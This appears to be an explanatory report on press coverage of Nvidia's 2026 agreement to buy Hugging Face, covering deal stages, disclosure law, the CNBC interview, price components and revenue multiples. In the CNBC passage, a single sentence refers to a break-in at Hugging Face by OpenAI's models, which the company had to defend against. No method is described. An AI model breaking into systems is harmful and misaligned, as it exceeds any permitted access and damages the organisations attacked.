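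Deutscher used the strongest wording, writing on SiliconANGLE that Nvidia "has reportedly bought" Hugging Face. Taken literally, this means the deal had already closed, which nobody had reported. "Reportedly" allows for the possibility that The Information was wrong about the deal, but "bought" would be wrong even if The Information was right. When Nvidia confirmed the deal a week later, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company "has agreed to buy" Hugging Face, an earlier stage than the August article had described.

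Some writers avoided saying what stage the deal had reached. Funk's (2026) headline, *NVIDIA Reportedly Makes A $12.9 Billion Power Play To Buy Hugging Face*, uses "power play", which could describe anything from a first offer to a signed contract. The article's web address contains the words "may acquire", and its summary says Nvidia is "rumored to buy" the company, though "rumored" slightly understates the evidence.

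TechRadar wrote in one article that Nvidia "wants to buy" Hugging Face, is "preparing to acquire" it, and is "set to close" the deal. The last phrase is the most confusing, because in everyday speech closing a deal means agreeing on terms rather than transferring ownership.

A few writers combined the two reports. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9bn* (2026), in Pakistan's The News International, says that Nvidia agreed to the purchase, then adds that "insiders say that the deal can fall apart even before signing", although Business Insider apparently had only one source. A day later, TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face Bet* (2026) said that "the agreement could still fall apart". Business Insider had given that warning about talks. It sounds odd if "agreement" means a contract, but it fits an agreement in principle quite well.

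Politis, from Cyprus, described both conflicting reports and the lack of confirmation in two sentences of its article *Nvidia Bets Big on Open-Source AI With Hugging Face Deal*. Headlines have less room for such detail, and most people who see a headline never open the article.

### Fortune's article as an example

Nolan's article for Fortune, published at 7:05 am New York time on August 27, contains most of these wordings at once.

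| Part of the article | Wording | Stage it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "Nvidia agrees to buy" | An agreement, signed or not |
| Page title, which search engines and shared links often display | "Nvidia nears $12.9 billion deal" | Talks that are almost finished |
| Summary | "in advanced talks" | Talks |
| First sentence | "is buying" | Unclear |
| Seventh paragraph | Business Insider's report of no signed agreement | Talks |

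Someone could see a link saying that Nvidia was nearing a deal, then open the article and read that Nvidia had agreed to one. Editors often rewrite a headline after publication and forget to update the page title, which may explain the mismatch. The page doesn't show which version came first.

Fortune credited reports by others in its headline, page title and first sentence, but didn't mention until the seventh paragraph that the two reports conflicted and that it "could not independently verify" either of them. That sentence was probably the most useful in the article for anyone deciding how much to believe.

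Fortune's technology newsletter ran a shorter version of Nolan's text the next day. The heading in Nusca (2026), *What Hugging Face means for Nvidia*, is "Nvidia may acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion". The text is also more tentative. Where Nolan had written that "the deal" would give Nvidia a foothold in open-source AI and that "the acquisition" would mark a return to cloud computing, the newsletter has "a deal" and "an acquisition". Fortune last updated the page on September 14, but the cautious heading is very likely the original, because nobody would have introduced "may acquire" after Nvidia had confirmed the purchase.

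The newsletter also cut the paragraph about the conflicting reports, so although its headline was more careful than Nolan's, its readers had less information about why care was needed.

On September 4, the day after the announcement, Fortune (2026) wrote that Nvidia "has agreed to acquire" Hugging Face, which is nearly the wording of the August 27 headline. The claim in August was based on one anonymous person, but by September Nvidia had confirmed it in a statement.

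### Which outlets had sources of their own

Bloomberg's story included a $1 billion package to keep Hugging Face's employees, according to AskFuzz, a machine-written summary of the version that the Indian broadcaster NDTV carried. The summaries of the two August 26 reports don't mention the package, so its inclusion is a good sign that Bloomberg did its own reporting.

AskFuzz doesn't date the Bloomberg story, but it places Nvidia's August 26 sales forecast in the week before the story. Bloomberg therefore published between Monday, August 31, and the announcement on Thursday. Its source correctly expected an agreement as soon as that week.

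Bloomberg's story also changed slightly in the retelling. Now財經's *【英偉達】彭博:收購AI公司Hugging Face最快本周落實* (2026), from a Hong Kong financial news channel, opens with market talk that Nvidia would soon complete the acquisition. Further down, it gives Bloomberg's weaker claim that the companies were in deep negotiations and had not yet reached a final agreement.

Reuters and AFP had no source of their own for the deal in their August 27 stories. Both credited The Information and added only background and their own requests for comment. Reprints of these stories in other papers therefore also traced back to one person who had talked to The Information.

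AFP's background paragraph distorted Nvidia's rejected 2025 offer. The Financial Times had reported an offer to buy a minority stake, but AFP described the offer's $7 billion valuation as the basis for "initial negotiations with Nvidia late last year". That phrase makes it sound as if the two companies had begun discussing a sale of the company then, and the August deal had been in the works for most of a year.

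CNBC may also have had a source, but the August articles that cite it don't mention one. It cited The Information for how the talks began. TechSpot quotes a fund manager, Siddy Jobe, from CNBC's August 27 coverage as saying that Hugging Face "fits perfectly" with Nvidia, but this opinion isn't evidence that the purchase was happening. Reuters and AFP cite the Financial Times only for its January story about the rejected offer.

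By September 2, three reports citing anonymous sources had named Nvidia as the buyer, and two gave a price of $12.9 billion. There was little doubt left about the buyer, but Business Insider and Bloomberg had both reported that the deal was not yet final.

### What the companies said in public

Neither company immediately responded to Reuters or AFP on August 26 and 27, and Nvidia did not respond to The Next Web. Nolan wrote that the companies "did respond" to Fortune but almost certainly meant "did not", since the article quotes no reply.

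According to AskFuzz's summary of the Bloomberg story, representatives of both companies "declined to comment". Declining, unlike not responding, shows that a company has seen the question and decided not to answer. If the summary is accurate, this was the only reply either company is known to have given a reporter about the deal before September 3. No outlet reported a denial.

None of the August coverage quotes Delangue, Huang, Thomas Wolf or Julien Chaumond on the reports of a deal. On August 27 CNBC published an interview in which, as TechRepublic quotes it, Delangue predicted that AI cybersecurity would become a huge market where "probably open models will be kings". That quotation is not about a sale, and Delangue may have given the interview before the news broke.

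On the August 26 call that followed Nvidia's quarterly results, Huang had told analysts that AI "has reached its inflection point" and was doing useful work, according to PYMNTS. Nobody had publicly identified Nvidia as a bidder yet, so analysts had little reason to ask about Hugging Face. Reporters covering the deal that night would have had good reason to quote any mention of the company by Huang. Reuters, Nolan and TechSpot all wrote about the deal within a day of the call, and none of them quotes such a remark.

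Nvidia disclosed that day that it had $18 billion committed to equity investments for the rest of its fiscal year, Reuters reported. The $12.9 billion for Hugging Face would take up more than 70% of that, but the $18 billion was most likely for other deals. "Equity investments" normally refers to stakes in companies that remain independent, and accountants treat the purchase of a whole company separately. Nvidia had also already promised the $18 billion, while the contract for Hugging Face was probably still unsigned.

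Nvidia's quarterly report was also unlikely to contain a hint. It covers the three months to July 26, and SEC guidance from 1989 generally lets companies leave merger negotiations out of such reports if disclosure would endanger the deal.

### Was Nvidia's silence a clue?

The Next Web called Nvidia's silence "the detail people are reading most closely", saying the company had been quick to deny reports it considered inaccurate in the past. The article gave no examples of such denials and didn't say who these people were.

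Nvidia has publicly disputed news reports before. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Justice had sent Nvidia a subpoena in an antitrust investigation. The next day Nvidia said it had asked the department and had not received one. In December 2025 CNBC reported that Nvidia was buying the chip startup Groq for about $20 billion. Nvidia quickly told reporters that it was not acquiring the company, only licensing its technology and hiring some of its staff.

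The Groq case is the better parallel because Nvidia was correcting a report about an acquisition. But Groq had already announced the licensing agreement, so Nvidia had no negotiation left to protect. Neither case shows how Nvidia would respond to a false report of a purchase when it had nothing to announce.

How strongly Nvidia's silence supported the reports depends on how often it would have stayed silent if they were false. Suppose a reader on August 27 thought there was an 80% chance that Nvidia was trying to buy Hugging Face, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that Nvidia would always keep quiet about a real deal but would deny a false report half the time. Silence is then twice as likely if the deal is real, so the odds rise to 8 to 1, or about 89%. If Nvidia never comments on takeover reports, silence is equally likely either way and the reader should stay at 80%.

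These numbers are invented, but even the favorable version gives only a modest increase. The Next Web was also writing before Nvidia had much time to reply, and a few hours without a denial was somewhat weaker evidence than a week without one.

The two reports disagreed on whether Nvidia was still negotiating the terms or had settled them and was waiting for the lawyers. The silence did not help settle this, because Nvidia had the same reasons to keep quiet either way.

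### Why the law favors "no comment"

US companies learned from *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, to be careful about denying merger talks. In 1976 Combustion Engineering began discussing a merger with Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. During 1977 and 1978 Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. In December 1978 its board approved a sale to Combustion at $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold for less after the first denial sued.

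The Supreme Court had to decide when merger talks become "material", meaning important enough to investors that a false statement about them can break securities law. Some lower courts had held that talks become material only once the companies agree in principle on the deal's price and structure, so a company could legally deny earlier talks. The Supreme Court rejected that test and told courts to weigh both how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. A false denial can therefore be illegal even if the two sides are far from agreeing on a price.

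But the Court did not require companies to reveal their negotiations. "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading," the justices wrote, and they treated "no comment" as generally equivalent to silence. A company in merger talks can therefore refuse to discuss them, but it takes a serious legal risk if it denies them. Confirming the talks early can attract rival bidders and unsettle employees, and the parties have often signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids it.

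The justices also considered the suggestion that "no comment" amounts to an admission, which is almost exactly the argument The Next Web would make 38 years later. The Court accepted that this may well be true of companies that deny false merger rumors and say "no comment" only when talks are under way. Lawyers therefore commonly advise companies to give the same "no comment" to every takeover rumor, true or false. If Nvidia follows that advice, its silence in August was not evidence for or against a deal, regardless of how it responds to reports of subpoenas.

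The size of the purchase would have been a poor reason for Nvidia to risk a false denial, when it could stay silent without penalty. Nvidia might have argued that the deal was too small to be material, since the price of Hugging Face was about twenty days' profit. It had just reported a quarterly profit of $59.7 billion, according to TechSpot.

Hugging Face had no publicly traded shares, so it faced less risk of lawsuits from investors. Its silence was even less informative than Nvidia's because the company never comments on coverage of its fundraising, as Delangue told reporters in September.

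### The four-day deadline

Under SEC rules, a listed company that signs a material definitive agreement outside its ordinary business must report it on Form 8-K within four business days. The four days start when the company enters into a binding contract. The SEC considered including non-binding letters of intent when it expanded the rule in 2004, but decided not to. An agreement in principle therefore doesn't trigger the deadline, however complete it is.

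This gave outsiders a way to test the two reports. If Nvidia had signed a contract by August 26 and considered it material, it had to file by Tuesday, September 1. Nvidia filed nothing about Hugging Face by then. This was some evidence that Business Insider was right that no contract had been signed, and that The Information's "has agreed to buy" had not meant a signed contract. But Nvidia could also have signed a contract and judged it too small to report.

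The contract date that later emerged fits this reading. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) dates the agreement to September 2, a week after the two reports. With Labor Day in between, Nvidia would have had until September 9 to file. It announced the deal the next day.

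## What did the companies disclose on September 3?

At 7:59 am New York time on Thursday, September 3, 2026, Nvidia published a blog post in which Jensen Huang announced the purchase. Four minutes later the company filed a Form 8-K with the SEC, and by 8:30 Huang and Delangue were on television together. According to the filing, the companies reached the definitive agreement on September 2, and Nvidia expects the purchase to close in the first half of 2027. In the interview, Delangue said he had approached Huang over the summer, and Huang said other companies had also been bidding.

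### Huang's blog post

Huang wrote in the first sentence of his post that Nvidia "has agreed to acquire" Hugging Face. The Information had used almost the same words eight days earlier, and neither wording makes clear whether anyone had signed a contract. Huang gave no signing date, conditions or closing date, and did not mention regulators. Near the end he wrote that Hugging Face's staff "will now bring their passion and expertise" to something bigger. Someone who read only the post could easily have thought the two companies would merge that week.

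Most of the post is about keeping the Hub open. Huang promised it would keep hosting open models "from every model builder", which includes Nvidia's competitors. Developers would also still be free to choose their cloud provider and their "accelerators", the GPUs and other specialized chips that run AI models.

The most specific promise is that Nvidia computing "will not be required" to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it. The promise still allows gentler pressure, such as making Nvidia hardware the default or cheapest option. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) says the thing to watch is whether Nvidia will steer developers toward its own products.

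It is also unclear whether anyone could enforce the promises. The Energy Mag writes that the Hub will stay open "under the terms of the deal", which sounds like a contract clause. But the article is a short summary of the Form 8-K, and the phrase may only mean that Nvidia stated this intention in the filing. Even a clause might not achieve much, because Hugging Face is unlikely to sue Nvidia once Nvidia owns it. Hugging Face's former owners might sue, but only if the contract gives them that right and they still care.

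Huang also mentioned an open letter that he had "recently" coauthored, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Nvidia says it signed the letter in July along with more than 200 companies and organizations. Huang used the letter to present the purchase as a continuation of what Nvidia already believed. The letter also helps date the talks, because Delangue later said they began after it came out.

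Huang addressed how the deal came about only in the post's second-to-last paragraph, where he wrote that he was "honored that Clem came to me" while thinking about the company's future. He didn't say when this happened or whether anyone else was interested.

### The Form 8-K

Nvidia filed the Form 8-K at 8:03 am, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), a page from a service that tracks and automatically summarizes such filings. Like the blog post, the filing came out before the US stock markets opened at 9:30.

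Two details support September 2 as the date of the agreement. The Energy Mag writes that Nvidia "finalized an agreement" that day, and the filing's main document has 20260902 in its file name. Companies usually use the date of the reported event in that file name, not the filing date. Both details come from the same filing, so they aren't independent evidence, but Nvidia had no obvious reason to get the date wrong.

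Nvidia expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approvals and "customary closing conditions". Such conditions usually let a buyer refuse to complete a purchase if, for example, a court forbids it or the seller's business suffers a severe and lasting setback before closing. The filing splits the price into about $11.9 billion for stockholders and up to $1.0 billion for a retention program.

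Nvidia's filing includes a new risk factor (a paragraph telling investors what could go wrong) about government restrictions on open models. The Energy Mag explains that some groups are lobbying for stricter controls and that many important open models come from China. If the US government restricted their distribution, the Hub could lose some of its most valuable content. Huang's post omits this warning and describes open models as a way to make AI safer and spread its benefits. This difference is normal because companies write announcements to persuade people, and they write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

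Nvidia filed the news under Item 8.01, "Other Events", with exhibits under Item 9.01. Companies may use Item 8.01 for news that no other item covers but that they think their shareholders would want to know, and it normally has no deadline. Contracts that fall under the four-day deadline go under Item 1.01, which also requires a description of the main terms.

Nvidia therefore seems to have decided that a $12.9 billion purchase was not material to a company of its size, though it hasn't explained its reasoning.

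This weakens an earlier clue, the lack of a filing by September 1. If Nvidia didn't consider this contract material, it could have signed in August without filing anything. The September 2 date is much better evidence of when the companies signed.

### What Huang and Delangue told CNBC

Huang and Delangue gave their fullest account of the deal on *Squawk Box*, CNBC's morning business show. The host, Becky Quick, began with the rumors that had circulated for "well over a week" and asked how the two had got together (CNBC, 2026).

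Delangue replied that during the summer Hugging Face had realized that open-source AI was "at a turning point" and needed more resources, scale and visibility. "So, we went to see Jensen," he said, "and a few weeks later, here we are." Quick asked whether the break-in by OpenAI's models had been the catalyst. Delangue answered that the attack had shown the importance of open models, because Hugging Face couldn't defend itself with closed ones and had to use open ones, but he didn't say it had been the catalyst. He then described a broader choice between a future in which everyone rents AI from a few companies and one in which people can own it.

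The need for resources is a change from July, when Delangue described the company as close to profitability and said it had barely touched its last funding round. Both statements can be true, because about $200 million is plenty for a business with 250 employees but would cover little of the cost of growing from 18 million users to 100 million, the goal Delangue gave on CNBC.

Huang said his first reaction to Delangue's approach was "oh, no", because he wished Hugging Face would stay independent. "But there are other bidders," he continued, "and $12.9 billion is what it took to close the deal". This was the first time anyone involved had said on the record that Nvidia had competition. Huang presumably learned of the other bidders from Hugging Face, which had an incentive to mention them while negotiating the price. But Delangue was in the same interview and didn't correct him.

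Quick asked three times who the other bidders were, once suggesting that they might be Hugging Face's existing investors. Delangue said it didn't matter too much, and Huang said that "it only matters who wins". Salesforce, one of those investors, may have been a bidder, but nobody has confirmed it. SiliconANGLE wrote that afternoon that Salesforce "reportedly sought to buy the company" before Nvidia did. In August the site had described only "interest", and the later article gives no new source for the stronger claim.

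Quick also asked about the reported plan to spend up to $1 billion on keeping Hugging Face's staff, and Huang confirmed it. Delangue began to say that they were not commenting on that, but Huang told him there was no reason not to. By then Nvidia had probably disclosed the plan in its SEC filing.

Delangue said that the three founders and the whole team would join Nvidia, and that Hugging Face would continue as an independent, neutral platform inside it. He didn't explain how a wholly owned business would stay independent. He also said that Huang had joined a meeting of the entire staff "just a few minutes ago", so at least some employees may have learned of the deal at about the same time as the public.

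Delangue told reporters that day that "the planets aligned", at the same briefing where he discussed earlier takeover offers, Forlini reports. Co-founder Thomas Wolf, the company's chief scientist, also made a statement on social media that day, and Nusca (2026) included it in *It's official*, in Fortune's technology newsletter the next morning.

### When the talks began

Other statements make Delangue's "few weeks" more precise. He told Quick that the discussions started after the July open letter. TechRadar reported in late August that the companies had been in contact for "the past couple of weeks", so they were probably talking by the middle of that month. The talks most likely began between late July and mid-August, which would mean that the companies went from a first conversation to a signed contract in about three to six weeks. Delangue said that the discussions "went quite fast".

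SiliconANGLE cites a separate CNBC article for the claim that talks began "a few weeks ago". That article may not be an independent source, since it could be repeating what Delangue had said on CNBC's program.

A summer start to the talks also contradicts the impression AFP gave in August that the two companies had been discussing a sale since late 2025.

### Does this fit with a bank looking for buyers?

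In August, Business Insider reported that Hugging Face was working with a bank to find out who might bid. Huang and Delangue didn't mention a bank, and their account makes the deal sound more like an agreement between old friends. Both accounts could be true, because a company can have a preferred buyer and still hire a bank to find others.

In August, CNBC had relayed a claim from The Information that the talks with Nvidia began after another suitor had shown interest. That claim is harder to reconcile with Delangue's account. Quick asked him whether he had gone to Huang first, and he said yes. But "first" most naturally means that Nvidia was the first company he approached, so another company could already have approached him.

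Suppose a cereal maker offers to buy a flour mill. The owner hadn't planned to sell, but starts to think about it and decides that a bakery chain would be a better buyer. The owner calls the chain, which is interested, and then hires a bank to find out what other companies would pay, partly so that the chain can't get the mill cheaply. Afterwards the owner can truthfully say "I went to the bakery first", and the chain can truthfully say that the owner approached it and that there were other bidders. A reporter who hears from one of the bank's contacts can accurately write that the mill is exploring a sale.

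Something like this probably happened at Hugging Face, although the order of the steps is uncertain. For example, the bank may have started work before Delangue saw Huang.

The accounts agree less on how far the sale had progressed by August 23. Business Insider's sources described early talks, and the outlet named no bidder. By Delangue's account, Nvidia had probably been in talks for at least a week or two by then, and three days later The Information's source knew the price. The bank's contacts may have seen only their own part of the process. A company getting its first call from a banker will naturally think the sale is just beginning, even if the seller is close to terms with another buyer.

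Both chief executives also had reasons to describe the deal as they did. Many of the Hub's users value its neutrality, so it helps Delangue to say that he chose Nvidia because their missions matched, not because it paid the most. Huang was about to ask regulators to approve the purchase, and a buyer that would have preferred the company to stay independent sounds less threatening than one that pursued it. Quick asked Huang whether Nvidia had paid $12.9 billion to keep other buyers from getting Hugging Face. Huang said no, and that the price was what the company was worth.

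Their account may still be true. It is specific on the main point, and no other source contradicts it. But the two men appeared together, had just signed a contract and had presumably agreed on what to say, so neither man's statement independently confirms the other's.

### How the press described the announcement

The first articles after the announcement were mostly accurate about the deal's stage. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion*, published at 9:14 am, opens with the statement that Nvidia "has agreed to buy" the company. Cirrone (2026) followed eleven minutes later with *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* for Fox Business. The German broadcaster DW used the same verb in its headline. Taha (2026) wrote in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* that Nvidia "will acquire" Hugging Face. All of these phrases put the change of ownership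 in the future.

Outlets that had covered the August reports often presented the announcement as the end of a story their readers already knew. SiliconANGLE used "confirms" in its headline, as did *'The planets aligned'*, a TechRadar article from September 7 (Hale, 2026). Nvidia did confirm the buyer and the price, but "confirms" can also suggest that Nvidia was admitting to a contract that already existed in August. The companies had signed it only the day before the announcement.

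Two headlines did not make clear whether Nvidia had bought Hugging Face or only agreed to, because headlines conventionally use the present tense for both. HotHardware's *It's Official* continues with "NVIDIA Buys AI Hub Hugging Face", but its first sentence says that Nvidia "has agreed to acquire" the company. DBTA's *NVIDIA Acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 Billion* says in its text only that Nvidia "is acquiring" it. Nusca's headline, "It's official: Nvidia will acquire Hugging Face", correctly put the purchase in the future.

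Nusca made a smaller mistake by writing that Nvidia agreed to the purchase on Thursday. The agreement dates from Wednesday, and the announcement came on Thursday. Anyone who relied on Huang's post could easily make this mistake, because the post has only one date.

A few writers went further and described Nvidia as already in charge. TechRadar's page summary describes Hugging Face as "snapped up by Nvidia". Axios referred to Nvidia's "ownership of Hugging Face", though in a sentence about what might happen later. Gizmodo incorrectly wrote that the platform and its 3 million models "will now be under Nvidia's management". Hugging Face's owners keep the company until the closing, and US antitrust law forbids a buyer from taking control of a business while a required review is pending. A developer who read Gizmodo's article on September 3 might have thought Nvidia could change the Hub's rules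 right away.

Huang added to the confusion when he told CNBC what it took "to close the deal". He meant getting Hugging Face to agree to it, but the legal closing was still months away.

Writers also disagreed about where the purchase ranks among Nvidia's deals. Fortune and Semafor call it the second-largest, behind the $20 billion Groq deal of December 2025. TechSpot wrote in August that it would be Nvidia's largest completed takeover. The ranking depends on whether the Groq deal counts as an acquisition, which Nvidia insisted it was not.

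On December 4, 2026, EconoTimes still described the purchase as "proposed" and expected to close in the first half of 2027 (*Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). The US Justice Department is reviewing how the deal could affect competition, according to Hess (*Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, 2026) and Stan (*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026).

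## How did the reported price change from stage to stage?

The reported price stayed close to $13 billion up to Nvidia's announcement. Business Insider reported $13 billion or more on August 23. On the evening of August 26, it reported more than $13 billion and The Information reported $12.9 billion. Nvidia announced a headline price of $12,930,300,000 on September 3. Some outlets then gave the price as $11.9 billion, which includes only what Hugging Face's stockholders receive and leaves out the retention program for employees.

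| Date | Figure | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 23 | $13 billion or more | Business Insider | The whole company, in a possible sale to an unnamed buyer |
| August 26 | More than $13 billion | Business Insider | The whole company, in a sale to Nvidia that was still under negotiation |
| August 26 | $12.9 billion | The Information | The price Nvidia had agreed to, apparently including the retention program |
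| September 3 | $12,930,300,000 | Huang's blog post | Stockholders and retention program together |
| September 3 | About $11.9 billion | Form 8-K | Stockholders only |
| September 3 | Up to about $1.0 billion | Form 8-K | Retention program only |

### Why $11.9 billion and $12.9 billion are both correct

Huang's post for NVIDIA gives only the total and doesn't mention payments to employees, so a reader would naturally assume it all goes to Hugging Face's owners. The Form 8-K, which Nvidia filed four minutes later, gives the amounts for investors and employees separately. PYMNTS's *Nvidia to Buy Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion in Open-AI Push* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story, has all three numbers: a $12.93 billion purchase, with roughly $11.9 billion for investors and as much as $1 billion in shares for employees who join Nvidia. A table in INDmoney's *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face for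 $12.9 billion* also presents the headline price as the sum of the two parts.

The Energy Mag put $11.9 billion in its headline and correctly described the $1.0 billion for employees as "additional", because its figure covered only the stockholders' part. The full price of $12.93 billion already includes the retention program, since the filing shows that stockholders receive about $1 billion less than that. Adding the program to the full price would count it twice and give a total of about $13.9 billion.

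Suppose the bakery chain announces a $10 million deal for the flour mill, with $9 million going to the mill's owner and up to $1 million to millers who come to work for the chain. One newspaper reports a price of $9 million and another reports $10 million, and both are correct. A third later hears about the millers' bonus and mistakenly adds it to the announced total, which already includes it, so it reports $11 million.

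Stockholders are selling their shares, while the retention program rewards employees for joining Nvidia and presumably for staying. US accounting rules generally treat a payment that employees lose if they leave as pay for future work, even when it is part of a takeover. The program could average $4 million for each of the company's about 250 employees, though Nvidia is unlikely to divide it equally.

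The headline price is less exact than it looks because it includes "up to" $1.0 billion for employees who join Nvidia. If some don't join, Nvidia may spend less on them, which would bring the total below $12,930,300,000. Purchase contracts also often adjust the price at closing for the seller's cash and debts. Nvidia also doesn't need to buy the Hugging Face shares it already owns from the 2023 round.

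SiliconANGLE correctly reported a price of "just over $12.93 billion" on September 3, but later in the same article gave it as $19.3 billion. The second figure is wrong, almost certainly because of a typing error, and no other outlet reported it.

### The emoji in the price

Nvidia announced the price to all eleven digits, though companies usually round such a figure to "about $12.9 billion". It did so because the digits contain a hidden joke: the first six are the Unicode number of the hugging face emoji, from which Hugging Face takes its name.

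Computers store every character as a number, and the Unicode standard determines which number belongs to which character. Compart, an online character reference, lists the hugging face as U+1F917 and dates it to June 2015, the year before the company's founding. The part after the plus sign is hexadecimal, a way of writing numbers with sixteen digits: 0 to 9, then A to F, where F stands for 15. Each place is worth sixteen times the place to its right, so the number converts to ordinary decimal form like this:

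1 × 65,536 + 15 × 4,096 + 9 × 256 + 1 × 16 + 7 = 129,303

The headline price of $12,930,300,000 is 129,303 multiplied by 100,000. In *Hugging Face Easter Egg*, Cook (2026) confirmed the conversion with a few lines of code on the evening of the announcement.

heise online's *WTF* (2026), a post from a German technology news site, says only that the price "could be" an allusion to the emoji. That is more caution than the case needs. Between $12.5 billion and $13.5 billion there are about 10,000 prices that are multiples of $100,000, and only one of them contains the emoji's number. Delangue also used the full figure when he announced the deal on X, in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's $12.93 Billion Hugging Face Deal Moves It Deep Into AI Software* (2026) reproduces. A chief executive doesn't normally write out five zeros for no reason.

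The number may also contain a reference to Nvidia, but this is not established. According to *英伟达收购Hugging Face的金额里，藏着两个彩蛋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf hinted when the deal was announced that the price held one easter egg for each company. *12 930 300 000 dollars* (Lausson, 2026) also describes two easter eggs, one referring to the emoji and the other to Nvidia.

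The ifeng article explains the second one as a color. Web designers write colors as six hexadecimal digits, two each for red, green and blue, and #129303 is a green that the article calls very close to Nvidia's. But the article doesn't quote Wolf, so the explanation could be the writer's guess. Delangue put a yellow heart and a green one after the sentence that gave the price, which fits the theory, but those are the two companies' colors, so he could have chosen them anyway.

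The greens are not that similar either. On a scale from 0 to 255, #129303 has 18 red, 147 green and 3 blue. Nvidia's brand color, #76B900, has 118 red, 185 green and 0 blue, which makes it lighter and much more yellow. If the color is the second easter egg, the companies probably found it rather than planned it, because the emoji had already determined all six digits.

### Had the companies settled the price by August 26?

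The headline price rounds to the $12.9 billion that The Information reported, which suggests that the two sides had settled the total, or nearly so, by August 26. Neither company has disclosed when they agreed on the price.

The Information's figure of $12.9 billion is unlikely to have been a lucky guess, because Business Insider had published a figure of $13 billion three days earlier and someone guessing would probably have repeated it. If The Information's source knew a figure that rounds to $12.9 billion, it was between $12.85 billion and $12.95 billion, so the total changed by less than 1% afterwards.

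The emoji makes it harder to tell how the price changed. Its digits fit only one price near $13 billion, so somebody could have suggested $12,930,300,000 at any point once the two sides were close to that sum. They may have picked the number before August 26, in which case The Information's source knew the final price and rounded it. Or they may have agreed on $12.9 billion and added $30.3 million for the joke in the last week. They could also have been heading for $13 billion, in which case the joke cost the sellers $69.7 million, or about half a percent.

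The last possibility would also help explain Business Insider's higher figure, if its source had heard about the negotiations at a slightly earlier stage. The filing makes payments to employees a less convincing explanation. The Information's $12.9 billion matches the total with the retention program included, so Business Insider's source can't have reached a higher number just by including it. The source could have counted the program twice, but then the figure would have been close to $14 billion.

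The match doesn't show whether the companies had also agreed on how to divide the money. They could have planned to pay stockholders the full $12.9 billion and later moved $1.0 billion of it to employees without changing the total. Bloomberg reported a $1 billion retention package in the week of August 31, so the companies had probably settled that part by then.

Other reporting from that week points to a nearly complete deal. On Monday, August 24, two days before its exclusive, The Information published a short item on Hugging Face's revenue with the summary line "The decade-old startup is nearing a deal to sell itself." Only a day earlier, Business Insider's sources had described the talks as early. On August 27, CNBC's own source would confirm only that an acquisition by Nvidia had been part of "ongoing and recent talks". The source gave no price, and "ongoing" suggests that something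 was still unsettled, though it could have been the contract's wording rather than the price.

### Where the revenue figure comes from

Much of the coverage judged the price against Hugging Face's annualized revenue of $150 million. That figure comes from the same August 24 item in The Information, which reported that annualized revenue had jumped 50%. By September 4, Estrada (2026) could write in *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision* that the company was "generating roughly $150 million in annualized revenue" without naming a source.

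Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, also gives $150 million for August 2026 in its company profile *Hugging Face*. Its longer series includes estimates of $53 million for the end of 2024, $81 million for the end of 2025 and $100 million for June 2026. But its August estimate probably comes from The Information, since both the figure and the 50% rise are the same.

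The $100 million figure has better support, because State of AI reports that Delangue himself posted in late June that the company had passed that level. The higher figure would mean that revenue grew by about 22% a month over the summer, up from less than 4% a month in the first half of the year. Demand for open models was rising, and a few large storage contracts could make a big difference to a company of this size. Part of the jump may also come from a change of measure, since the July interview with Delangue referred to annual *recurring* revenue, which normally excludes one-time sales, while The Information's figure is for annualized revenue, which may include them.

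Annualizing sales from a short, strong period can give a misleading figure for the full year. In late August, Hugging Face introduced a robotic duck on rollerblades and sold more than $5 million worth in five days, according to SiliconANGLE. At that rate, the duck would bring in $365 million a year. It probably came too late to affect The Information's number.

A seller also benefits if buyers and reporters use the higher revenue figure. A price of $13 billion is 130 times revenue of $100 million, but 87 times revenue of $150 million. The Information's item appeared one day after the first report of a possible sale. The figure may still be accurate, but neither company has publicly confirmed it.

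### What the multiples say

A revenue multiple is a company's price divided by its yearly revenue. Estrada gives a multiple of about 86 for Hugging Face, which is correct for the headline price. Counting only the part of the price that goes to stockholders, the multiple is about 79, which is arguably a better measure of what Nvidia is paying for the existing business.

| Transaction | Price or valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
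|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia purchase, headline price | $12.93 billion | $150 million | 86 |
| Nvidia purchase, stockholders' part | About $11.9 billion | $150 million | 79 |
| Nvidia purchase, headline price with June revenue | $12.93 billion | $100 million | 129 |
| Hugging Face's 2023 funding round | $4.5 billion | $30–35 million | 129–150 |
| Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter | $7–8 billion | $140 million | 50–57 |

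The choice of revenue figure affects the price-to-revenue multiple much more than the choice of price does. On August 24, State of AI used the $100 million that Delangue had announced, calculated a multiple of about 130, and concluded that investors valued Hugging Face just as they had in 2023, when the multiple was about 128. Three days later, when the price had hardly changed, the same site published *Hugging Face Just Sold for a Lower Multiple Than It Raised At* (2026), which used $150 million, found a multiple of 86, and argued that Nvidia was getting a discount.

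The 2023 multiple is also uncertain, because that year's revenue is an estimate. Victor and Efrati, in *Salesforce Leads Financing of AI Startup at More Than $4 Billion Valuation*, reported at the time only that the multiple was more than 100. If the $150 million figure is right, the multiple probably fell between 2023 and 2026. That doesn't by itself make the purchase cheap, because investors pay high multiples for very small companies when they expect revenue to grow enough to justify the price, and Hugging Face's revenue had grown about fivefold since 2023.

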